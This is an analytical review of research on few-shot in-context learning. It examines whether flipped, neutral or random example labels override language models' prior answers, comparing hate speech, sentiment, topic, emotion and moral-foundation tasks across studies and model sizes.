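Patching shows that these values are enough to restore the answer, but other parts of the model may also produce the same error. When Liu switched off the heads in Pythia that pushed hardest towards "cat", the model still got the dogs wrong and its accuracy with balanced examples fell, whereas removing a few heads in GPT-J helped. The tasks were also very simple, the largest model had 8 billion weights, and a prompt with one label contains no flipped mapping to learn. Liu's experiment is good evidence that late layers can override a familiar answer,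 but not that the same layers apply flipped labels to hate speech.

Liu also argues that the results contradict the Bayesian theory, but they may be compatible with it. The result for the all-"cat" prompt fits the theory, since that prompt is strong evidence for a task whose answer is always "cat". Liu's argument relies on the prompts with assorted nonsense labels, where the model gave "dog" almost no probability. Liu reasons that these labels fit no sensible concept, so they should have left the model free to answer "dog". But a model could reasonably infer from such a prompt that the answer must be one of the listed words, whatever they mean.

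His other argument is that a Bayesian model would not compute the right answer and then discard it. But Bayesian inference combines a prior with evidence, and a model could do this by computing the prior's answer first and adjusting it afterwards. The familiar answer would then appear in the middle layers and change later, as it did in both experiments. This pattern doesn't show that the adjustment is the right size, and the tests by Falck and colleagues suggest that it often isn't.

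### Do larger models simply notice more?

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* offers a mathematical explanation, based on two simplified models, for why larger models tended to follow flipped labels more readily. Small models concentrate on the few most important features, while large ones also cover minor features, which makes them more sensitive to noise.

The first simplified model has a single layer and predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Its size is the number of features it can use, *r*. After *M* examples whose labels contain random errors of variance σ², the label errors add about

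*r*σ² / *M*

to the model's prediction error. Doubling the model's size doubles the harm from noisy labels, and doubling the number of examples cancels the increase. In return, the larger model misses less of the real signal.

The second model has two layers, and its size is measured by its number of attention heads. The label depends on whether two hidden features match. If a small model covers 8 important features and a large one covers all 1,024, random variation in the examples affects the small one about 36% as much as the large one. In both cases, size makes this difference only if there was noise in training as well as in the prompt.

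Reversing every label differs from adding random noise, though. In the first model, predictions are proportional to the labels, so reversing every label reverses every prediction, whatever the model's size. In the second, the best solution consists of mirrored pairs of units that don't depend on the labels' overall sign, so reversing every label changes nothing at any size. Neither model starts with a prior about what the labels mean. The theory may therefore explain why scattered wrong labels disturb large models more, but it doesn't explain how large models override a prior.

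The researchers tested the distraction idea in real models by adding an irrelevant sentence to film reviews. Llama-2-13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama-2-70B attended to both. The result fits the theory, but the test compared only two models on 100 prompts.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, seem to have found the opposite effect of size. They included the test item among the examples, with a wrong label. On tasks the models recognised, such as naming capitals or the colours of objects, smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones tended to rely on what they had learned in training. The Bayesian theory helps reconcile this result with flipped-label tests. It predicts that a capable model should discount one wrong label among several correct ones, because that label is probably a mistake, but a mistake is no longer a plausible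 explanation when every label is reversed.

When models did not recognise a task, such as labelling emotions in short conversations, the pattern changed. They copied the label of the most similar example, and larger models did so more because they were better at spotting the similarity. Zhao and colleagues judged recognition by checking whether a word for the task, such as "capital", became prominent in the model's internal state at the label. It did when the labels were real capitals, but not when they were "foo" and "bar". Larger models can therefore be more or less likely to follow a label, depending on whether they have another basis for their answer.

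### The texts pull on the answer too

Examples related to an answer can make a model more likely to give it, even when their labels don't favour it. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J four news stories, each labelled with a different topic. When all the stories had something to do with business, the model gave "business" an average probability of 34% on a balanced test set. When they leaned towards sport, "business" fell to 28% and "sports" rose from 25% to 30%. The labels and their order were the same both times, so the difference came from the texts.

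Jang and colleagues correct for this by estimating which labels the example texts favour. They remove each example in turn, ask the model to label it using the others, and repeat this with the removed example's words in random order. They then divide the model's probabilities for a new input by the average of these predictions. Across 27 datasets with eight examples, the correction raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with neutral ones. Part of the apparent failure to learn a mapping is therefore a general bias towards certain labels, which can be removed by adjusting the model's output probabilities.

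The method would probably help less with flipped labels, which Jang and colleagues did not test. Because it divides every prediction by the same set of numbers, it can correct a model that predicts "positive" too often, but it can't reverse the link between praise and "positive", which favours different labels for different reviews.

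## Is hate speech harder to relabel than sentiment or topic?

Several studies flipped labels on both hate speech and factual tasks, using the same models and the same kind of prompt. Hate speech was about as easy to relabel as sentiment, and easier than some tasks that involve no values. These results mostly don't suggest that value-laden labels resist contrary examples more than factual ones do. The only hint of a difference comes from comparing models before and after instruction tuning.

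"Hate speech" also means different things in different studies. Krishna Kumar used ETHOS, as did Wei and colleagues. Kossen and colleagues used sentences from a white supremacist forum, and the most useful figures from Pan and colleagues come from tweets about immigrants and women. One of these datasets may be much easier for a model than another.

### Why a small fall in accuracy can hide a large flip

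When eight flipped examples replaced eight correct ones in Krishna Kumar's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 45 points of accuracy on short film reviews but only 13 on the hate speech dataset ETHOS. The smaller loss doesn't by itself show that hate speech is harder to relabel, because the model was right about only 66.8% of ETHOS comments even with correct examples and so had much less accuracy to lose. The flip share corrects for this by dividing the actual fall by the largest possible one.

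| Task | Correct → flipped | Fall in points | Largest possible fall | Flip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.8% → 53.7% | 13.1 | 33.6 | 0.39 |
| Short film reviews | 92.5% → 47.4% | 45.1 | 85.0 | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase | 64.6% → 44.7% | 19.9 | 29.2 | 0.68 |
| Duplicate questions | 78.4% → 71.6% | 6.8 | 56.8 | 0.12 |

On this measure, hate speech is fairly close to film reviews, with a difference of 0.14. The largest difference, 0.56, is between paraphrase detection and duplicate-question detection. These factual tasks are nearly the same, since both involve judging whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. We can therefore infer very little about the role of values from the smaller difference between hate speech and film reviews.

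Random mistakes in the test labels also don't affect the flip share, which matters for hate speech because annotators disagree about it. If a share *e* of the test labels is wrong, regardless of what the model answers, an accuracy of *a* is measured as *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), and *f* changes in the same way. The fall *a* − *f* and the largest possible fall 2*a* − 1 both shrink by the factor 1 − 2*e*, which cancels in their ratio. With 10% of the labels wrong, a 40-point fall would be measured as 32 points, but the flip share would stay the same.

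Mistakes in the example labels don't cancel, because they weaken the evidence in the prompt. Disagreement between the model and the dataset also weakens it, because flipping a label the model disagrees with makes that label match the model's prior. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with 66.4% of the ETHOS labels and 90.4% of the film-review labels. Out of eight flipped ETHOS examples, then, about 5.3 would contradict the model's prior and 2.7 would support it, a surplus of 2.6 against the prior. For eight flipped film reviews, the figures are about 7.2 and 0.8, a surplus of 6.5. The hate speech prompts therefore contained less than half as much net evidence for the flip, which could easily explain the lower flip share.

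### Eight models, no consistent order

Krishna Kumar also reports results for seven other models. The table gives each model's flip share after eight examples and its accuracy on ETHOS with no examples.

| Model | ETHOS accuracy, no examples | Flip share, hate speech | Flip share, short film reviews | Flip share, duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (instruction-tuned) | 30.2% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
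| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.0% | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67.8% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3% | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 62.8% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

All eight models flipped further on hate speech than on duplicate questions, and five flipped further on hate speech than on film reviews. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what one would expect if values made labels harder to override.

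But some of the high flip shares for hate speech come from models that were bad at the task. Without examples, Gemma-3-1B labeled only 30.2% of the comments correctly, so it already agreed with the flipped labels about 70% of the time. With eight flipped examples, that agreement fell to 64%. Its flip share of 0.81 compares two prompts that both include examples, so it doesn't show that the flipped examples overrode a prior the model already had.

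Surprisingly, one flipped example led to higher accuracy on ETHOS than one correct example in five of the eight models. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 71.0% with a single flipped example, but only to 42.5% with a single correct one. The models are unlikely to have learned what hate speech is from a wrong label. Perhaps the example changed how likely they were to answer "HATE", though the study did not test this. With more flipped examples, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy fell steadily to 35.9%, so the labels eventually had the expected effect.

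Four models had an accuracy of about 60% or more on ETHOS before seeing examples, which makes their results easier to interpret. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B flipped further on hate speech than on film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flipped less, and Mistral-7B-Instruct flipped about equally on both. Across these four models, neither task was consistently harder to relabel.

### Why topic looks hardest of all

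Kossen and colleagues provide a better test for larger models because they used many more examples and measured confidence as well as accuracy. Flipping the labels raised the entropy of LLaMA-2-70B's predictions by 0.26 on hate speech, 0.17 on film reviews and 1.00 on news topics. Because the maximum entropy rises with the number of labels, the table also gives each increase as a share of that maximum.

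| Task | Labels | Examples per label | Extra entropy, flipped | Share of maximum | Accuracy lost, flipped | Accuracy lost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective | 2 | 40 | 0.10 | 14% | 1 | 30 |
| Short film reviews | 2 | 70 | 0.17 | 24% | 2 | 35 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 38 | 0.26 | 37% | 0 | 29 |
| Entailment | 2 | 14 | 0.26 | 37% | 7 | 14 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 24 | 0.40 | 36% | 13 | 27 |
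| News topic | 4 | 11 | 1.00 | 72% | 51 | 24 |

The last two columns give the loss in percentage points compared with correct labels. With flipped labels, an answer counts as right if it follows the new mapping.

After this adjustment, the results for hate speech, entailment and financial sentiment are almost identical. Flipping the labels reduced the model's confidence more on hate speech than on film reviews, but the film-review prompts contained nearly twice as many examples. In the two smaller LLaMA-2 models, however, film reviews showed much larger increases (0.52 and 0.48) than hate speech (0.10 and 0.19).

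News topic still stands out, probably because of how the researchers flipped its labels. A task with two labels requires the model to learn only one swap, but news topic has four, which the researchers rotated so that world news became "sports", sport became "business" and so on. The model had to learn four replacements from about 11 examples each. Financial sentiment, whose labels were also rotated, had the second-largest loss of accuracy in the table.

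The problem is worse with short prompts. If four topics are equally common, a random draw of eight examples leaves out at least one topic 38% of the time, and the model then has to guess part of the mapping. Krishna Kumar also rotated the labels for topic and entailment, which has three labels in that study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the rotated answer 24% to 27% of the time on the two entailment datasets, below the 33% expected from guessing. So topic and entailment, the cleanest factual controls, were among the hardest tasks to relabel, but mostly for reasons unrelated to facts or values.

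### A complete flip on hate speech

The most striking result in the table is for hate speech, where LLaMA-2-70B followed the flipped labels as accurately as the correct ones (a difference of zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points). It was less certain of its answers with the flipped labels, but its prior no longer made them less accurate.

The model must have been using the link between sentences and labels, rather than just repeating whichever label was more common in the prompt. If most of the sentences share one label, repeating the more common label would work equally well with correct and flipped labels. But it would also work with random labels, because Kossen and colleagues drew them from the training data, which kept each label about as common as before. Random labels instead lowered the model's score by 29 points.

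Hate speech was also a partial exception to the rule that later examples have more influence. When the researchers switched the mapping partway through the prompt, LLaMA-2-70B's results on hate speech looked similar whichever mapping came last. A clear difference appeared only at other switching points, especially after 30 examples.

Other models did not flip as completely. When the labels were flipped, the ten models in the study lost between 0 and 53 points of accuracy on hate speech and between 2 and 63 on film reviews. Five models lost more on hate speech, and the other five lost more on film reviews. Many of these differences are small compared with their standard errors, which are mostly between 4 and 8 points. Nine of the ten models lost more on news topic than on hate speech.

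Wei and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different hate speech dataset, ETHOS. In many model families, flipped labels reduced the accuracy of large models but not small ones, and the paper lists ETHOS, financial sentiment and entailment as clear cases. Results for individual datasets appear only in charts, and each point is based on 100 test items, so small differences between tasks would be hard to detect.

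Two other papers tested hate speech, but their results don't help answer this question. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* uses hate speech to illustrate its flips but reports only the average over 16 datasets. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* includes hateful tweets in its evaluation but not among the three datasets it names where the tuned models clearly followed flipped labels. Those three are only examples, so the omission doesn't show that the models failed on hateful tweets.

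### Is hate speech just harder to learn?

Results with neutral labels help show whether a model is resisting the word "hateful" or simply can't learn the distinction from examples.

On this test, hate speech is harder than sentiment but perhaps not as hard as entailment. With eight examples per label, the two smaller Codex models in Wei and colleagues' study did no better than guessing on ETHOS, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%. Among the PaLM models, the big improvement on ETHOS came between 8 and 62 billion weights, while on entailment it came only with the 540-billion-weight model. Even small models often beat guessing on film reviews and financial sentiment. So if a small model doesn't flip its answers on ETHOS, the task's difficulty is a more obvious explanation than its moral content.

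The 80% score also limits how inconsistent the ETHOS labels can be. If a third of the test labels contradicted any rule a model could learn, no model could score above about 67%. Annotators may have disagreed about many comments, but the labels they settled on follow a pattern a good model can learn from 16 examples.

The tweets that Pan and colleagues used seem harder to relabel. The table gives accuracy with 32 examples for the largest model they tested in each of three families. In two of the tasks, the model classifies a tweet's stance on atheism or feminism, and the last task uses an entailment dataset.

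| Task | Labels | davinci (GPT-3) | LLaMA-65B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | Random | 57% | 64% | 48% |
| | Neutral | 64% | 68% | 58% |
| | Correct | 66% | 78% | 51% |
| Stance on atheism | Random | 29% | 38% | 27% |
| | Neutral | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| | Correct | 37% | 60% | 26% |
| Stance on feminism | Random | 28% | 45% | 40% |
| | Neutral | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| | Correct | 37% | 63% | 50% |
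| Entailment | Random | 43% | 36% | 45% |
| | Neutral | 52% | 62% | 43% |
| | Correct | 49% | 43% | 47% |

On hate speech, davinci did about equally well with neutral and correct labels. The two-point difference is well within the noise, because the researchers tested GPT-3 models on only 150 items per dataset. LLaMA-65B scored 10 points higher with correct labels than with neutral ones, so the meaning of the labels helped that model considerably.

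### Why would meaningless labels beat real ones?

Oddly, davinci identified a tweet's stance on atheism correctly 51% of the time when the labels were meaningless numbers, but only 37% of the time when they were real words. One possible explanation is that the model has views about atheism, or about what counts as atheist, and real labels lead it to use those views.

A simpler explanation is possible, because Pan and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the labels. With real labels, the prompt included a question such as "Is the stance feminist?" and the model answered yes or no. With neutral labels, the prompt contained only the tweet and its label. The question may have confused the model, since a tweet about feminism can also take no side. Isolating the effect of the label words would require using the same bare template for both sets of labels.

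The results with random labels suggest that the question did mislead davinci. It scored 29%, which is below chance for two or even three labels. It may have had a general tendency to answer "yes" or "true", which happened to be wrong for most tweets. Such a bias towards a word needn't involve any opinion about religion.

The share of tweets with each stance could also affect the results. Correct and neutral labels both preserve how common each stance is, but the researchers chose random labels with equal probability, which removes that information. If about half the tweets took the same stance, a model could reach 51% with neutral labels by always answering with the most common number. Davinci's accuracy with neutral labels rose from 33% with eight examples to 51% with 32, which fits either learning which stance each number stood for or learning only which number was most common.

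The advantage of meaningless labels over real ones isn't specific to disputed subjects either. LLaMA-65B did better with real labels on both stance tasks but 19 points worse with them on entailment, so in that model the effect is at least as strong on a factual task.

### A hint from instruction tuning

Hate speech does seem to behave differently in one comparison. Kossen and colleagues tested two Falcon models with and without instruction tuning. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when it had to follow flipped labels instead of correct ones, so a higher number means more resistance to the flipped labels.

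| Task | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B, tuned | Falcon-40B | Falcon-40B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 20 | 42 | 20 | 53 |
| Short film reviews | 49 | 63 | 15 | 29 |
| Financial sentiment | 34 | 48 | 36 | 45 |
| Entailment | 10 | 11 | 25 | 48 |
| News topic | 63 | 71 | 58 | 49 |

In both pairs, tuning increased the loss more for hate speech than for any of the other eight tasks in the study. Hate speech also changed the most among the two-label tasks in Krishna Kumar's comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with its tuned version. Tuning lowered the flip share by 0.42 on hate speech, 0.20 on duplicate questions, and 0.12 on short film reviews.

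One would expect this if tuning taught the models a firmer view of hate speech, as developers might well want. The agreement across three pairs of models is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. The increase for Falcon-40B was 19 points larger on hate speech than on film reviews, with a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could explain the difference. Entailment, which has nothing to do with values, also rose by 23 points in that model.

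Tuning may also have taught the models how to do the task, which is different from teaching them a view about it. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B classified only 40.5% of ETHOS comments correctly, while its tuned version classified 66.4% correctly. The untuned model may have flipped so readily because it had almost no usable prior for the examples to override. Tuning made much less difference on film reviews, where both versions scored about 90% without examples.

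Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM on several tasks, including the hate speech dataset ETHOS. They report that instruction tuning made the models follow flipped labels less on every dataset, but not whether the effect was largest for hate speech, which could help settle the question. A better test would compare tuned and untuned models that do equally well on hate speech and on a factual control, and would include models tuned on human preferences.

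### Changing the word without changing the standard

Even if a model followed flipped hate speech labels perfectly, this would not show that examples can change its values, because it could sort the comments into the same two groups and swap their labels. LLaMA-2-70B may have done this, since it separated the sentences equally well under both label mappings.

Flipping the labels tests how strongly a model associates the word "hateful" with its usual meaning, not whether it would accept a different standard for what counts as hateful. The results suggest that, in untuned models, this association is no harder to override than those for "duplicate" or the entailment labels.

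Accuracy over a whole dataset also doesn't show how a model labels the comments on which people's standards differ. None of these studies reports separate results for comments on which the annotators disagreed, so the flip share for hate speech could be high even if the examples had no influence on the comments that a moderator most needs to settle.

A model trained to be careful about abuse might also resist relabelling by refusing to call a slur "not hateful", and these methods would miss that. Kossen and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a refusal could not appear in their results. Krishna Kumar let the models write their answers but excluded any that matched no label. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave such answers to only 0.2% of ETHOS comments, compared with 12.2% of long film reviews, so it was apparently willing to classify abusive text.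 But there it was asked only for its own judgement, and the paper gives no matching figure for when it was asked to call hateful comments harmless.

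## What happens on emotion and moral judgement, where people disagree?

Flipped labels are artificial, since nobody sincerely marks every insult as harmless. A more realistic conflict arises when people's honest labels differ from the model's prior, as many do on emotion and moral judgement. For example, one reader may find a sarcastic tweet angry and another may find it sad, while the model calls it joyful.

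Most of the evidence comes from one research group at the University of Southern California. In its experiments, larger models stayed closer to their priors than smaller ones did, which seems to be the opposite of the trend in the flipped-label experiments.

### The pull of the prior

*The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on two datasets in which one text can have several emotion labels. SemEval contains tweets labelled with any of 11 emotions, such as anger, pessimism and trust. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments, and the researchers merged its 27 emotions into seven. The models ranged from Gemma and OLMo, with 7 billion parameters each, to LLaMA 2 70B and GPT-3.5, and were given 5, 15 or 25 examples with the human labels.

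They then ran each model again with random labels, which they took from other texts in the same dataset so that emotions still appeared in natural combinations. These answers served as an estimate of the prior. To compare two sets of labels, they mainly used the Jaccard score, which is the number of labels the sets share divided by the number of different labels in both together. The pull of the prior is the difference between two similarities:

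pull = similarity(answers after real labels, answers after random labels) − similarity(answers after real labels, human labels).

Suppose people label a tweet "anger, sadness". The model answers "anger, disgust" after real examples and "anger, disgust, pessimism" after randomly labelled ones. Its first answer has a similarity of 1/3 to the human labels and 2/3 to its second answer, so the pull is 1/3.

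The pull was mostly positive and stronger in larger models. It was greater for LLaMA 2 70B than for LLaMA 2 13B, and very large for GPT-3.5. Only smaller models ever had a negative pull, which means their answers were closer to the human labels. GPT-3.5 matched the human labels about equally well whether its examples had real or random labels.

Adding examples did not generally reduce the prior's influence. On SemEval, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 up to 85 examples, chosen for their similarity to the tweet it had to label. Its answers were still closer to its prior than to the human labels. LLaMA 2 13B did not show this pattern in the longer prompts.

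Chochlakis and colleagues tested whether the models did poorly only because assigning several emotions at once is hard. They replaced the human labels in the examples with answers the model had given when the examples had random labels, and scored its new answers against labels from that same source. GPT-3.5's score almost doubled, so the answer format alone can't explain its poor results with human labels. But this doesn't show that the models learned from the substitute labels. The larger models did no better with more examples, and they may have given the same answers without them.

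### What a positive pull can hide

A positive pull doesn't necessarily mean that a model's priors limited what it learned from the examples. Suppose human labels are so unpredictable that even an ideal classifier matches them only 60% of the time. A model that has learned everything it can would also score 60%. If its priors already gave most of the same answers, its answers with random labels might match its answers with real labels 80% of the time. The pull would then be 20 points, although the model had nothing left to learn.

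The emotion datasets did contain more for the models to learn. A much smaller classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, beat all the large models, by more than 50% on GoEmotions. But it learned from a full training set, while the large models saw a few dozen examples at most. Twenty-five tweets provide little information about 11 emotions, some of which may appear only once or not at all. The large models may have had too little evidence to learn from, however strong their priors were.

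Larger models also gave more repeatable answers when the researchers changed the random labels. This alone can increase the pull, because two sets of answers from a model with repeatable answers will resemble each other more than two sets from an erratic one. Chochlakis and colleagues found that answers after real labels were often at least as repeatable as those after random labels, so the prior's stronger influence wasn't merely due to its answers being more repeatable. Repeatability could still distort comparisons between model sizes, since a larger model's answers could be more repeatable under both conditions.

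### One person's labels or everyone's?

The human labels may have been part of the problem. Datasets usually combine several people's answers by majority vote, and different people may form the majority on different texts. Suppose half the annotators call any mention of a politician's rank an appeal to authority and half never do. If three randomly chosen people label each comment, a comment that mentions rank will get the label about half the time. Each person has followed a simple rule consistently, but the pooled labels look random on the comments where the rules differ.

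In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024), Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues tested whether models follow one person's labels better than pooled ones. They used GoEmotions and Reddit comments labelled with six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They found groups of two or three people who had labelled many of the same texts, which gave them five annotators for morality and six for emotion. Each prompt had 45 examples. Within each group, the prompts used the same texts in the same order and differed only in the labels.

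Six models generally matched individuals' labels better than the pooled labels. On moral foundations, the pooled labels were the worst or second-worst match of the six sets of labels for five of the six models. On emotion, they usually ranked fifth of seven.

However, much of this gap existed before the models saw any real labels. The pool also tended to rank low in comparisons with the models' random-label answers. It ranked closer to the middle on improvement from real labels, at the 39th percentile on average. The study is therefore good evidence that pooled labels are further from the models' priors than most individuals' labels are, but weaker evidence that models learn less from the pooled labels.

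The model also tended to score higher or improve more for annotators who agreed less with the pool. Of 24 correlations between an annotator's agreement with the pool and the model's score or improvement, 17 were negative. Six of the negative correlations and one of the positive ones were statistically significant. Each correlation covers only five or six people and treats each person's three runs as separate data points, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

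Every model except LLaMA 2 70B scored much higher on two of three measures with the labels of the person whom the models matched best than with the pool's labels. This is a best case, though, since the highest of several individual scores will often beat the pool's by chance.

### A habit with "authority"

The most direct test of learning from one person concerns annotator 01. While writing explanations for the labels, the researchers noticed that this annotator chose "authority" more often than others did, even when a comment mentioned only one authority figure. A moderator might want this kind of shift in a label's boundary.

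The table shows how well the models matched this person's use of two labels, first after random examples and then after real ones. The score is F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the person's labels that the model found with the share of the model's labels that were right. In the columns marked "reasoning", 15 examples also included a written explanation that made the habit clear.

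| Model | Authority | Authority, reasoning | Equality | Equality, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.33 | 0.20 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 → 0.28 | 0.08 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.30 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.13 | 0.04 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.27 | 0.24 → 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.35 |
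| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.22 |

Scores for "authority" rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.11 on average. Chochlakis and colleagues contrast this with "equality", a label for which they had noticed no clear habit. But scores for "equality" also rose in nine of 12 comparisons, by 0.05 on average, and the scores varied a lot between runs. The researchers acknowledge that the number of "authority" labels is a possible confound. A model could also have gained by giving the label more often, without learning when this person used it.

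Even after the models saw real examples, no score for "authority" was above 0.40. They seem to have moved towards this person's standard but were far from adopting it. The BERT-based classifier still did much better than the large models on pooled labels, and the researchers conclude that pooling explains only part of the large models' poor performance.

### Does it help to explain the labels?

Explanations might help where labels alone do not. On tasks such as tracking a coin, examples with step-by-step reasoning got a small model to flip its answers. Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested explanations on emotion and moral foundations. They asked experts to explain the labels in the examples, then compared prompts with 5 or 15 explained examples to prompts with 5, 25 or 45 unexplained ones, using 100 test texts from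 each dataset.

Explanations greatly improved the smallest model's results on emotion but barely helped the best models. They gave no clear benefit on moral foundations. To estimate what they call a "reasoning prior", the researchers also scrambled the prompts so that the explanations and labels came from different texts. The larger models' answers to intact prompts were closer to their answers to scrambled prompts than to the human labels.

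Changing only the labels, while keeping the right explanations, made about as little difference as using another expert's explanations. Keeping the right explanations weakens this result as evidence against learning, because an explanation that describes a writer's anger already points to "anger", so a model can sensibly ignore a random label beside it.

The researchers then read the models' own explanations and judged whether each was reasonable and whether the label followed from it.

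| Model and prompt | Dataset | Reasonable explanation | Label follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, intact | Moral foundations | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini, scrambled | Moral foundations | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini, intact | Emotion | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini, scrambled | Emotion | 89% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B, intact | Moral foundations | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B, intact | Emotion | 90% | 98% |

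Chochlakis and colleagues take the high scores after scrambled prompts as a sign that the examples have virtually no influence on the models. The emotion results fit this reading well. On moral foundations, however, the share of labels that followed from the model's explanation fell from 87% to 48% when the examples were scrambled. The labels and explanations in the scrambled examples were unrelated, and the model partly reproduced this mismatch in its own answers, so the examples did influence it.

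### When the answer is already in the prompt

In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models a task they call "Label-in-a-Haystack". They included the text to be labelled among the prompt's examples, with a label attached, then asked the model to label it again. The instruction was still to classify emotions or moral foundations, but the model could answer by copying the label it had been given. Prompts had between 5 and 75 examples.

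On SemEval, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B usually copied the label in the prompt when it was the human one, but often did not when it was random. With a random label in the prompt, their answers were closer to the human label, which was not in the prompt, than to the random one. Smaller models copied both kinds of label more often.

People also tended to dislike the labels that the better models failed to copy. The researchers asked six colleagues whether a dataset's label was reasonable and, where the model had replaced it, which of the two they preferred.

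| Model and dataset | Judged reasonable when the model copied it | Judged reasonable when it did not | Preferred the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, SemEval | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 38 |
| GPT-3.5, SemEval | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
| GPT-4, SemEval | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 41 of 56 |
| GPT-4o mini, SemEval | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, GoEmotions | 28 of 37 | 6 of 23 | 25 of 26 |

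The colleagues had no such preference for the models' ordinary few-shot answers. They chose GPT-3.5's answer over the dataset's label in 33 of 60 cases and GPT-4's in 28 of 60. So when a strong model gives an answer that differs from a label in its prompt, the label is often poor. Some of the prior's effect on SemEval may therefore come from mistakes in the data. But all six judges were male student researchers aged 20 to 28, and they, like the model, could treat a sincere but unusual label as a mistake.

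On GoEmotions and moral foundations, most models copied different annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even though some annotators agreed with each other very little (a Jaccard score as low as 0.433). They copied pooled labels less often. This fits the earlier finding that models match individual annotators better than pooled labels, but copying one answer is much easier than applying a person's standard to a new text.

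Chochlakis and colleagues repeated the test on a factual task, classifying whether a question asks for a person, a place, a number or something else. The models corrected random labels very strongly there too, so this behavior isn't specific to subjective tasks. On moral foundations, however, GPT-3.5 didn't clearly correct random labels, and smaller models treated random and human labels much alike.

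If moral labels were unusually hard to override, we would expect the opposite order. However, the comparison is imperfect because many comments in the moral dataset have no label, while the random labelling always assigned at least one. The researchers suspect that this affected the results.

One part of the study comes closer to testing a disputed standard, using sentences with slurs that some LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. Annotators had judged each sentence twice, once assuming the writer belonged to the group and once assuming the writer was an outsider. The prompt didn't state this difference, so the model could learn it only from the labels. All the models tended to do better with the outsider labels, but the more capable ones also learned to label group members' uses harmless, and improved with more examples. Some of this success was probably copying, because the prompt could include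 the correct label for the test sentence.

### Why would larger models move less?

Wei and colleagues found that larger models were better at overriding their priors, at least without instruction tuning. The emotion results seem to contradict this, but larger models may stick to their priors more for reasons unrelated to emotion or values. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. Another asked for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ended in "heavy". On the π task, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest, and on the quotation task GPT-4 did worse than guessing.

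Such trends may not continue in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion weights on the contest's 11 winning tasks and found that performance kept falling with size on only four. However, McKenzie and colleagues report that the largest PaLM model still did no better than guessing on the redefinition task.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how both size trends could be true. Suppose a larger model doubles both the influence of the examples, *E*, and the influence of the prior, *P*. The chance that the model follows the examples is again σ(*E* − *P*).

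| Examples | Small model: *E*, *P* | Follows examples | Large model: *E*, *P* | Follows examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many clean flips | 3, 2 | 73% | 6, 4 | 88% |
| Few or inconsistent human labels | 1, 2 | 27% | 2, 4 | 12% |

Increasing model size then strengthens whichever influence was already stronger. That could be the examples when the prompt has dozens of consistently flipped labels, and the prior when it has ordinary emotion labels, because those are noisy and mostly match what the model would have predicted without them. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody has measured *E* and *P* separately on these datasets.

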